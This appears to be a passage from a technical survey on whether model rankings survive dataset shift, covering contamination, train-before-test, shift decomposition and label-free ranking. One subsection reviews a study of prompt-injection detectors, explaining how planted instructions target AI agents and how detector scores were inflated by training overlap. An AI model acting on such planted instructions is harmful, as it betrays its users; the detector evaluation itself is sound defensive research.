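Whether a ranking changes depends on where each model makes its mistakes, as well as on how much the two datasets differ. Suppose the reviews now include translated ones, on which F is ten points better than G.

| | F's advantage | Source | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | +5 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Long reviews | −15 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
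| Translated reviews | +10 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| **F's overall lead** | | **+3.5** | **−4.5** | **+5.5** |

Each target replaces half of the short reviews with a kind of review that made up 10% of the source. Both targets are equally far from the source by standard distance measures calculated from these percentages, but F loses its lead on one and extends it on the other.

Distance still limits how much the lead can change under pure covariate shift. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in shares, is 0.4 for both targets. The lead can change by at most this distance times the gap between F's largest and smallest advantages, or 0.4 × 25 = 10 points. If F had led by more than 10 points on the source, no target at this distance could have reversed the order.

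Real datasets are often too far apart for this limit to help. Salaudeen and Hardt's classifier could tell ImageNet and ImageNot images apart with 97% accuracy. If equal numbers of images came from each dataset, that accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.94, which would allow almost any reversal. But the nine architectures kept their order when retrained on each dataset.

The distance between the old and new data does not reliably predict how much accuracy even a single model loses. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested warning systems for two models that make predictions from tables of data. Some of the shifts in their 14 datasets reduced accuracy and others were harmless, but tests that only compare inputs can raise an alarm in both cases. Their own method measures how easily the model can be made to reverse its predictions on the new data without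 losing accuracy on known examples. Its signal tracked the harm done rather than the size of the shift. Even a perfect alarm for F would not determine how F ranks against G, because G might have lost more accuracy.

Looking at where the two models disagree is more useful. When both models give the same answer, d(x) is zero whatever the correct label is, so their accuracies cannot differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. Measuring this share requires no labels. It can be much larger on the target. D'Amour and colleagues found that two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on about 25% of ImageNet images from the classes in ObjectNet, but on 51% of the ObjectNet images.

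A team choosing between two models therefore needs to label only target inputs on which the models disagree. Suppose F and G disagree on 8% of a large unlabelled target set, and the team labels 200 of those cases at random. F is right on 70, G is right on 110 and neither is right on 20. G's estimated lead is 0.08 × (110 − 70)/200, or 1.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.5. Random sampling from the whole target set would require about 2,600 labels for the same precision.

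## Rankings when the training data differs or is unknown

In most of the studies described so far, the researchers knew what the models had trained on. With a large language model, outsiders often cannot tell whether a benchmark is in-domain or cross-domain. If one model on a leaderboard trained on thousands of questions like the benchmark's and another trained on none, the leaderboard compares an in-domain score with a cross-domain one.

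### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark designers used to specify both the training set and the test set. Now developers choose their own training data, which they often keep private, while other people choose the test sets and often put them online. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how test questions can end up in the training data. A developer may collect them with other web pages, or store the questions that evaluators send to its models and train on them later.

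Even a small overlap between the training data and the test questions can change a ranking. Suppose a model would normally answer 70% of the questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 10% of them. If those questions are of typical difficulty, it scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 70 = 73% and ranks above a model that scores 72% with no overlap.

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues looked at the main models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Only nine models had enough public information to judge the overlap between their training data and the test data. Developers had released the training data for four of these models and published an analysis of the overlap for the other five. This standard was lenient, because the study did not assess the quality of the analyses.

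Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation, for example by giving a model the start of a test item and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. But finding no signs is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the test data. A developer can train a model not to reveal its training data, and some methods only detect text that appeared in training many times.

*Overlap* here means that the same examples appear in both training and test data. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses a broader standard: a model is also contaminated if it trained on other examples from the test's distribution. By that standard, ordinary in-domain training counts as contamination when the aim is to measure what a model can do without that training.

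### Practice on the same kind of task

A model can also benefit from training on material that merely resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it cheating. Some developers add instructions and worked answers to the pretraining data, while others choose their data mix by its effect on benchmark scores.

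They tested 56 base models, meaning models without later instruction tuning, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). To compare newer and older models fairly, they fitted

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN,

where r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same multiple-choice or maths data, the gap was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant.

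Memorised test questions do not explain this well, because the gap between newer and older models depended on the format of the test. In a *cloze* test, the evaluator compares how probable the model makes each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. The table gives the size of the gap in percentage points. The newer models led wherever the gap was above 2 points, and none of the smaller gaps is significant.

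| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal fine-tuning | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 12.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The questions are the same in both formats, so the newer models' advantage was mostly in answering multiple-choice questions rather than in knowing more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap by fine-tuning copies of older models on the task data. The copies scored about 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. Fine-tuning both groups further removed the difference.

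Unequal preparation also affected how model families ranked. Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining data included instruction data, beat Llama 2 and Pythia on both benchmarks at equal computing power. After equal fine-tuning, none of the three was clearly better.

### Train-before-Test

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) asked whether equal preparation would also make different benchmarks produce similar model rankings. They tested 61 open models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, maths and medicine.

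For each of the 1,464 combinations, they fine-tuned the model for five passes over at most 50,000 examples from the benchmark's own training set. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They then ranked the models on each test set and calculated Kendall's τ for all 276 pairs of benchmarks. For comparison, they did the same with *direct evaluation*, which tests each model unchanged.

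After fine-tuning, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Ignoring ties, about 24% of model pairs changed order between two typical benchmarks under direct evaluation, and about 12% did after fine-tuning. The largest improvement was for Natural Questions Open, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Qwen1.5-14B ranked around 50th on that benchmark before fine-tuning and around 14th afterwards.

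| Average τ between benchmarks | Direct evaluation | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| All models and benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Statistically insignificant differences counted as ties | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Ten benchmarks with over 2,000 test examples | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| The two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Pythia models only | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
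| Models with 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Agreement under direct evaluation was no higher on the ten benchmarks with the most test examples, so small test sets do not explain why it was low. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, a weaker form of preparation, raised the average τ for all models to 0.61.

Train-before-test, like the ImageNot study of image classifiers, compares model rankings in cells (A, A) and (B, B) of the train-by-test matrix, where models are trained and tested on the same dataset. So it does not show that a model trained on A keeps its rank when tested on B.

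### Different abilities or unequal preparation

Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the conflict between benchmark rankings comes from models being unequally prepared for the tests, rather than from their having different strengths, which is the usual explanation. A single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the models' scores after fine-tuning, up from 70% before, and this factor rose with the computing power used in pretraining.

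To test whether fine-tuning itself created the agreement, the study ranked the base models before any fine-tuning. It ranked them by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on documents written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. These rankings had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, which is good evidence that the agreement reflects something already present in the base models. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51.

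Unequal preparation cannot be the whole explanation. The Pythia models all trained on the same collection of text, yet their rankings agreed poorly under direct evaluation (0.25). A more likely cause is that they were all badly prepared. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Pythia models of every size did no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K, so their order on those benchmarks means little. Fine-tuning may therefore improve agreement partly by raising weak models above guessing, even when they were equally prepared.

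The average of 0.76 also depends heavily on differences in model size, but people with limited hardware are often choosing between models of similar size. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ was only 0.28 after fine-tuning, so roughly 36% of pairs still changed order. Some of this is probably noise, but a high τ across all 61 models still doesn't help much in choosing between two models of the same size.

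The choice of benchmarks matters too. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. Including those might have lowered the 0.76. They also left out one benchmark whose ranking under direct evaluation was negatively correlated with almost all the others. Including it would have lowered the 0.52. Most of the 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. For open-ended tasks, *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) still describes predicting the best base model after further training as an unsolved problem.

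A comparison can be unfair even when every model gets the same training data, because the result can depend on which data the evaluator picks. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a set of maths problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

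The proposed method needs only one labelled example. It first trains the model on that example by reinforcement learning, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often. Accuracy varied by less than a point with the choice of example. In a separate check, the model scored almost the same on questions held out of this training as on those used in it, so memorisation of particular questions is not a serious concern.

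With this preparation, a base maths model scored nearly as well as versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. Those versions had led it by 27 points on average in published results, but the results came from several papers, so differences in testing may have inflated the gap. One fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead, which suggests that the preparation does not erase all differences between models.

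### Models used as they come

One objection is that most users never fine-tune a model. If a model answers a clinic's questions well because its developer trained it on similar ones, the clinic benefits from that training and has no reason to remove its effect from the score. Outsiders also cannot fine-tune many commercial models, and many newer benchmarks have no training set.

Zhang and colleagues accept most of this. Their preprint (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommended train-before-test as a default part of benchmarking, but the published version presents it as a complement to direct evaluation. Their leaderboard, LM-Harmony, is aimed at people who will fine-tune a model on their own data.

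For a team that will use the model unchanged, direct evaluation is the right method, but it should be on the team's own task. Unequal preparation matters to these users as well, because it can make a public benchmark a poor guide to their task. A developer may have prepared the model for the benchmark's format and not for the team's. The newer models' 12-point lead on ARC, for example, would have been real for a user who needed multiple-choice answers, but it disappeared in the cloze test of the same questions.

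### Fifteen detectors, one of which trained on the benchmark

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows how much training exposure can distort a benchmark ranking. It compares 15 prompt-injection detectors, classifiers that flag text containing instructions planted to mislead an AI system. The BIPIA benchmark consists of emails, tables and answers to coding questions. AgentDojo and τ-bench (unrelated to Kendall's tau) contain the records and messages that software tools return to an AI agent.

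The table gives the share of planted instructions that six of the detectors caught. Liu set each detector's threshold separately on each benchmark so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | **95.1%** | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | **82.2%** | **100.0%** |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
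| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

Across all 15 detectors, the tau between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, and 52 of the 105 pairs changed order. Removing PIGuard, which fell from first to 13th, would raise tau only to 0.12. Tau was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. Unrelated rankings of 15 detectors would produce taus with a standard deviation of about 0.19, so neither of these two values is clearly above zero, but a moderate relation is also possible.

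PIGuard's published training data include 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. Liu tested it only on planted instructions from BIPIA's test half, none of which appeared in the training data. However, the training inputs came from the same generator as the test inputs and had the same form, and 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails appeared in them word for word. PIGuard's 95.1% is therefore mainly an in-domain score. Horizon-Labs used BIPIA only for evaluation, so its 37.7% is a cross-domain score. Ranking the two by these scores shows which detector does better on BIPIA, but not which would do better on data new to both.

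Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 planted instructions used in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the texts containing those instructions and 55.8% of the texts containing the other nine, so training on the exact wording did not help. Horizon-Labs trained on agent-style inputs and came first on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and either benchmark.

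This explanation fits PIGuard well but is less convincing for the detectors as a group. Only two of the 15 have enough published training data to audit. Sheltron was also trained on agent-style inputs, yet it caught just 20.1% on AgentDojo, while Prismor was trained on ordinary prompts and caught 72.2%. Liu suggests that AgentDojo's planted instructions resemble ordinary prompts, which is plausible but was not tested separately.

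The ranking by false-alarm rate at the detectors' default thresholds was much more stable, with a tau of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. The rates themselves were less stable. ProtectAI v2, for example, wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless texts on AgentDojo and 67% on τ-bench. A team could use AgentDojo to rule out detectors that raise too many false alarms, but not to choose the best one, because a detector that never flagged anything would rank first. As with the capsule models, whether the ranking transfers depends on the metric.

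### What to record about training exposure

For each benchmark result, a report should state what is known about five things: test examples in the training data, other training examples from the same source, training on the same task or format, use of the benchmark during development, and any preparation by the evaluator. Here is how this would look for two of Liu's results.

| | PIGuard on BIPIA | Wolf Defender on AgentDojo |
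|---|---|---|
| Test examples in training data | No planted test instructions found; 31% of harmless emails found | Unknown |
| Training examples from the same source | 1,116 | Unknown |
| Same task or format | Yes | Unknown |
| Benchmark used in development | Unknown | Developer reports tests on data derived from AgentDojo |
| Evaluator's preparation | No fine-tuning; threshold set on the harmless test texts | No fine-tuning; threshold set on the harmless test texts |

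If it is not known whether a model's training data contained test examples, the record should say "unknown", not "no". If someone has searched the training data, the record should name the search method, because a search for exact copies misses paraphrases. If the evaluator fine-tuned the models, the record should also name the fine-tuning data and give the number of examples, since both can change the scores.

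When the training data are private, the evaluator should record the exact model version, its training cutoff date, and the date the test became public. If the test questions were written after the cutoff, the model cannot have memorised them, though it may have been trained on similar ones. Without more information, the evaluator should report the relation between training and test data as unknown rather than call the result in-domain or cross-domain. A second test with new questions or another answer format can show whether a model's lead depends on familiarity with the original benchmark.

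## Classifying shifts by inputs, labels and the relation between them

The term "cross-domain" does not specify what changed between the source and the target. The most common classification distinguishes three types of shift: covariate shift (inputs), label shift (class frequencies) and concept shift (the relation between inputs and labels). Real pairs of datasets usually combine these shifts, so an evaluator also needs to know how large each one is and how much it affects the models.

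### Causal direction

In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed a unified vocabulary for these shifts under the general name *dataset shift*, meaning any difference between the joint distributions of the training and test data. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) adopts their definition and cites Storkey's rule that covariate shift is the better assumption when the inputs cause the label, and label shift when the label causes the inputs.

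A cause can become more or less common without changing how it works. Flu causes fever, so the share of flu patients with a fever should be similar in summer and winter, which keeps P(X|Y) fixed. Education affects income, so a graduate's chance of a high salary may be the same in a region with more graduates, which keeps P(Y|X) fixed. The rule makes an assumption plausible but doesn't guarantee it, since a new strain of flu could cause fewer fevers.

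The choice of assumption can decide which model ranks first. In the earlier flu example, 80% of the clinic's flu patients and 10% of its other patients have a fever. In winter, the share of patients with a fever rises from 17% to 31%, but nobody has tested the winter patients for flu. The clinic is comparing two classifiers, one that diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever and one that never diagnoses flu.

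| | Patients with flu | Flu among patients with a fever | Accuracy of "fever means flu" | Accuracy of "nobody has flu" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 10% | 47% | 89% | **90%** |
| Winter, assuming covariate shift | 16% | 47% | 82% | **84%** |
| Winter, assuming label shift | 30% | 77% | **87%** | 70% |

The fever records are consistent with both winter rows. Flu causes fever, so the label-shift row is more plausible, and the clinic should expect the ranking to reverse.

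### Splitting one model's loss

With labels from the target, an evaluator can measure the shifts instead of assuming one. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed DISDE, a method that splits the rise in a model's average error into three terms. It does this mainly by comparing how the model does on source and target labels using only inputs that are common in both datasets.

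If p(x) is the density of input x in the source and q(x) its density in the target, DISDE defines a *shared input distribution* as

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is large only where both datasets have many examples, and zero where either has none. Nobody can draw examples from s directly, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two datasets are the same size, each example gets a weight equal to the classifier's probability that it came from the other dataset. Inputs typical of only one dataset therefore count for little. A correction to the weights handles datasets of different sizes.

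Suppose 75% of the source's reviews are short and 25% are long, and the target has the opposite mix. A short source review gets a weight of 0.25 and a long one gets 0.75, so the shared mix is half short and half long. The model makes errors on 10% of short reviews and 20% of long ones in the source, and on 20% of short reviews and 30% of long ones in the target.

| Inputs | Labels | Share of short / long | Error on short / long | Average error | Change |
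|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 75% / 25% | 10% / 20% | 12.5% | |
| Shared | Source | 50% / 50% | 10% / 20% | 15.0% | +2.5 |
| Shared | Target | 50% / 50% | 20% / 30% | 25.0% | +10.0 |
| Target | Target | 25% / 75% | 20% / 30% | 27.5% | +2.5 |

The three changes add up to the full rise of 15 points. The first 2.5 points come from harder inputs that the source contains but that are more common in the shared mix, so giving them more weight in training may help. The next 10 points come from concept shift, and reducing it may require new labels from the target or an extra input feature. The last 2.5 points come from inputs that are more common in the target than in the shared mix, and collecting more examples of them may help.

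Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts with known causes, and then on satellite images. The table gives each term in percentage points.

| Model and shift | Source to shared inputs | Concept shift | Shared to target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia → Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, people up to 25 → all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
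| Satellite images, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first case, they had deliberately left education out of the data. Marylanders are more educated on average, so people with the same recorded details had different chances of being employed in the two states. DISDE correctly attributed most of the loss to concept shift, with a standard error of about one point. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

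For the satellite images, Cai and colleagues used each network's internal features instead of the raw pixels. They compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that makes source and target features hard to tell apart. DANN reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from concept shift by about as much, and it did no better on the target than ordinary training. Both methods were tested on the same two datasets, so the split between the two kinds of loss depends on the features as well as the data. An evaluator who wants to use one description of a dataset pair for many models therefore needs a fixed set of features.

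With fixed features, DISDE can also help explain a change in ranking. Subtracting one model's three terms from another's splits the change in the gap between them into three parts. This never requires source labels for inputs that the source lacks, unlike the two-sum formula in the section on how a shift reverses a ranking. Like that formula, it cannot split a change in F1, and it compares only two datasets at a time.

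### Concept shift in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used DISDE to build WhyShift, a benchmark of real shifts in tabular data, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Three of its five datasets come from US Census surveys and are used to predict income, house moves and public health insurance. The other two cover traffic accidents and taxi journeys. They compared 22 algorithms, including logistic regression, tree ensembles and methods designed to resist shifts. With about 200 settings per algorithm and several source–target pairs, they trained more than 86,000 configurations.

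To measure how common concept shift was, Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to the best XGBoost model (a tree ensemble) on each pair. Concept shift accounted for over half of the fall in accuracy in 87.2% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. They suggest that missing variables are the cause. A census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income, while a photograph usually contains everything needed to label it.

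For seven pairs, they plotted the source and target accuracy of every configuration and fitted a straight line.

| Source → target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| House moves, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
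| Accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Health insurance, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, younger → older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The line fits the two pairs with little concept shift much better than the other five, so accuracy on the line is a weaker guide when concept shift is large. But among those five, the share of concept shift does not predict the fit. The taxi data have the largest share and the best fit, while the accident data have the smallest share and almost no linear relation. The evidence for a good fit under covariate shift is also limited, because it comes from only two pairs, one of which Liu and colleagues created by resampling people by age.

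The algorithms' rankings also varied a lot between the seven targets. Methods that train for a worst-case distribution were competitive on three targets and did badly on the rest, while tree ensembles were competitive on six. Some of the reordering may be noise, since 11 of the 22 algorithms use XGBoost as their base and generally scored about the same as it did.

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier tabular benchmarks hid this problem because they contained little concept shift. They measured it with *relative regret*:

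relative regret = (target error of the source-trained model) / (lowest target error of any model of that type) − 1.

If a source-trained model has an error rate of 15% and the best possible model of the same type has 10%, the relative regret is 50%. Relative regret was small in popular datasets such as Adult and COMPAS for models trained on the largest demographic group and tested on the smallest. The measure resembles Calderon and colleagues' target drop, but is expressed as a ratio. Both require enough target labels to train a model.

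Identifying concept shift can lead to a remedy, as it did for Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues trained one model on each domain's labels, weighted both towards inputs the domains share, and used a decision tree to find where their predictions differed most. The gap was large for college-educated people in business, education and similar jobs. They guessed that English proficiency mattered and added it as a feature, which cut the fall in accuracy from about 10 points to 2. The same feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so a remedy for one target may not help on another.

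### TableShift and pooled correlations

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as health, finance and education. In each task, the target consists of groups that the training data leave out, such as other schools, regions or types of insurance. They found a strong linear trend between source and target accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81. The accuracy of a well-tuned tree ensemble fell by between 1.3 points, when predicting income in other regions, and 34.5 points, when predicting pupils' answers in other schools.

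The two results are compatible because TableShift's correlation pools all 15 tasks, while WhyShift fits a separate line to each pair of domains. A pooled correlation can be high simply because some tasks are easier than others in both domains. Here is a made-up example with two models:

| | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, model A | **90** | 80 |
| Easy task, model B | 89 | **82** |
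| Hard task, model A | **60** | 50 |
| Hard task, model B | 59 | **52** |

The pooled correlation is above 0.99, even though the ranking reverses in both tasks. TableShift's headline correlation is therefore of little use to a team deciding whether to trust the source ranking for its own task.

TableShift includes exploratory measurements of changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X), though Gardner and colleagues did not set out to separate their effects. The clearest result is for P(Y), where source accuracy and the change in class frequencies together account for 99.3% of the variation in target accuracy. Methods designed to handle such changes did not remove this relationship. Gardner and colleagues also found that no method consistently beat ordinary ones such as XGBoost, and that methods designed for robustness across domains reduced the fall in accuracy from source to target partly by lowering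 source accuracy.

TableShift attributes much of the loss to class frequencies, and WhyShift attributes it to P(Y|X). These can be the same change, because label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too. DISDE is usually applied to inputs, and would then count any loss from that change in P(Y|X) as concept shift. Cai and colleagues note that DISDE can also use the label instead of the input, which separates the effect of class frequencies from changes within each class. Running it both ways would show whether a loss attributed to concept shift comes mainly from class frequencies. TableShift acknowledges that it uses "label shift" loosely for any change in P(Y), so its result does not show that P(X|Y) stayed fixed.

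Neither benchmark shows how common concept shift is in general. TableShift includes only tasks with a statistically significant fall in accuracy, and WhyShift's figure covers only falls of more than eight points. Both leave out pairs on which average accuracy barely changes, although model rankings can still change on them.

### Inputs that the source does not contain

Concept shift cannot be measured on inputs that the source lacks, which is why the two-sum formula can be undefined. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves that the problem is in the definition of concept shift, so more data from the same source would not solve it. If the target includes regions where the source has zero probability, any values of the source's P(Y|X) in those regions are equally consistent with the source distribution. The average difference between the source's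 and target's P(Y|X) over all target inputs can then take arbitrary values.

DISDE avoids the problem by measuring concept shift only on shared inputs and assigning the remaining loss to the input terms. If the datasets share no inputs at all, it cannot be used. Chen and Xia instead compare each source input with nearby target inputs, in three steps:

1. Find the cheapest way to turn the source's inputs into the target's, where moving an input costs more the further it goes. This is known as optimal transport. A small added penalty makes the solution unique.
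2. Use the total cost, including the penalty, as the measure of covariate shift.
3. Take the pairs of source and target inputs that the solution matches, and average the distance between their label distributions. This is the measure of concept shift.

For labels 0 and 1, the distance in step 3 is the difference between the two inputs' probabilities of having label 1. The measure is well defined even when the datasets have no inputs in common, but it does not isolate a change in P(Y|X). Suppose that in both domains everyone aged 60 has label 1 and everyone aged 40 has label 0. The source is 90% people aged 40 and the target is 90% people aged 60. This is pure covariate shift, and both ages occur in both datasets. But the optimal matching pairs 80% of the people with someone of the other age, so the concept-shift measure is about 0.8, whereas DISDE's concept-shift term would be zero. Chen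 and Xia prove that their measure equals the ordinary one when the two input distributions are identical, labels are deterministic and the penalty is zero.

Noisy labels cause a separate error. In practice each example has only one observed label, so the estimator averages the distance between the observed labels of matched examples. With deterministic labels, this adds no bias. With noisy labels, it overestimates concept shift by at most

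√(source irreducible error) + √(target irreducible error),

where the irreducible error is the smallest average squared error that any model could achieve. Suppose that all inputs are identical and that 90% have label 1 in both domains. The true concept shift is zero, but two randomly chosen labels differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so the estimate averages 0.18. The bound is much looser, at √0.09 + √0.09 = 0.6. Computing the same estimate between two random halves of the source would reveal how much of it is noise.

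The covariate-shift measure is also biased when inputs have many features, so two samples from the same distribution can look far apart. The bias shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N examples and d features. With ten features, halving it takes about 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many examples. To correct for this, Chen and Xia split each dataset in half, measure the distance between the halves, and subtract the effect of these distances from the distance between the datasets.

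They use the two measures to set an upper limit on a model's target error:

target error ≤ source error + k₁ × covariate shift + k₂ × concept shift.

k₁ depends on how sharply the model's output and the loss can change, and k₂ depends on the loss alone. In a test on 120 enzyme families, the estimated limit followed the actual error well, and Chen and Xia concluded that large concept shifts explained why models failed on new families. Part of that apparent concept shift could come from matching enzymes that are not very similar. The limit is a poor way to rank models, because the model with the lower limit can have the higher error.

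### Working without target labels

Domain classifiers and transport distances need only unlabelled inputs, but every direct measure of concept shift described here needs target labels. Some methods try to avoid needing those labels by assuming a particular form of shift. *Factorizable joint shift* is a broad assumption that includes both covariate and label shift. Under this assumption, the probability of each input–label pair is multiplied by one factor that depends on the input and another that depends on the label.

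Tasche shows that unlabelled target data cannot fully identify such a shift without further assumptions. In the clinic example, a winter fever rate of 31% is compatible with any flu rate between 0% and 100%. If half of the patients had flu, the assumption would imply that 94% of those with a fever had it. Knowing the target's class frequencies would identify the shift, and estimating them may take few labels. If the true flu rate were 30%, testing 100 randomly chosen patients would estimate it with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, usually enough to rule out the 16% implied by covariate shift.

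Other methods use the models' own behaviour on unlabelled data. Rammouz and colleagues used a second model to predict which examples a classifier would get wrong, then ranked domains by predicted accuracy. Gemma-3-12B was the best error predictor for the city tweets, with an average rho of 0.635, but it scored −0.015 on product reviews, where LLaMA-3.1-8B was best at 0.392. True accuracy varied less between review categories than between cities (standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.8 points), so small errors in the estimates changed the order more easily. Models with similar accuracy would probably be hard to rank for the same reason.

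*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the more relevant task of ranking models on one target. It applied ten label-free methods to 1,444 trained image and text models and 29 target datasets. The table gives the rho between predicted and true rankings for three of the stronger methods. ATC counts how many predictions exceed a confidence threshold set on source data, Agreement measures how often models agree with one another, and COTT compares the predicted labels on the target with the source's class frequencies.

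| Target | What changes | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | new images, same recipe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| iWildCam | camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | worst subgroup only | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

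The methods did very well on ImageNetV2, but the models' source accuracy already gives almost the right order there, so a label-free prediction adds little. On Camelyon17, source accuracy is a poor guide and a good prediction would be valuable, but Agreement ranked the models in roughly the wrong order. A fair test of any label-free method should therefore include the source ranking as a baseline.

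Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods succeed on NICO++ because it has large covariate shift and little concept shift. This fits the fact that concept shift can't be measured without target labels, but they did not vary the two shifts separately to test the explanation. They have better evidence that shortcuts cause the failures on subgroups. A model that associates blond hair with women can be confidently wrong about blond men, which misleads any method that relies on confidence. The failures did not occur when they tested the methods on individual object categories, without a strong shortcut.

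No method was reliable on every target. Dispersion, which measures how well a model's features separate its predicted classes, was the best method on CheXpert, with a rho of 0.78, but had a rho of −0.85 on CivilComments. Without target labels, a team could not tell whether its own target was more like CheXpert or CivilComments in this respect.

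## Classifying shifts by features and subgroups

Covariate, label and concept shift describe how the input as a whole relates to the label. But a model may rely on a shortcut in only part of the input, or do badly only for some groups of people. Several research teams have therefore classified shifts by the features or groups that change, partly to find out whether the best training method depends on the type of shift.

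Most of their experiments apply different training algorithms to the same network and rank the results, with ordinary training as the baseline.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) separate the features that determine an image's label from its other features. They assume the determining features occur in both domains and have the same relation to the label in each. The other features can then cause problems in two ways.

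Under *diversity shift*, one domain has feature values that the other lacks, as when a model trained on photographs and paintings has to classify sketches. Under *correlation shift*, both domains have the same feature values, but those values go with different labels, so a shortcut learned in one domain fails in the other.

Let p(z) and q(z) be the densities of a non-determining feature z in the source and target. Let S be the set of values found in only one domain and T the set found in both. Then

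D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either domain. The definitions assume that each class has the same frequency in both domains, which researchers can arrange by reweighting the data.

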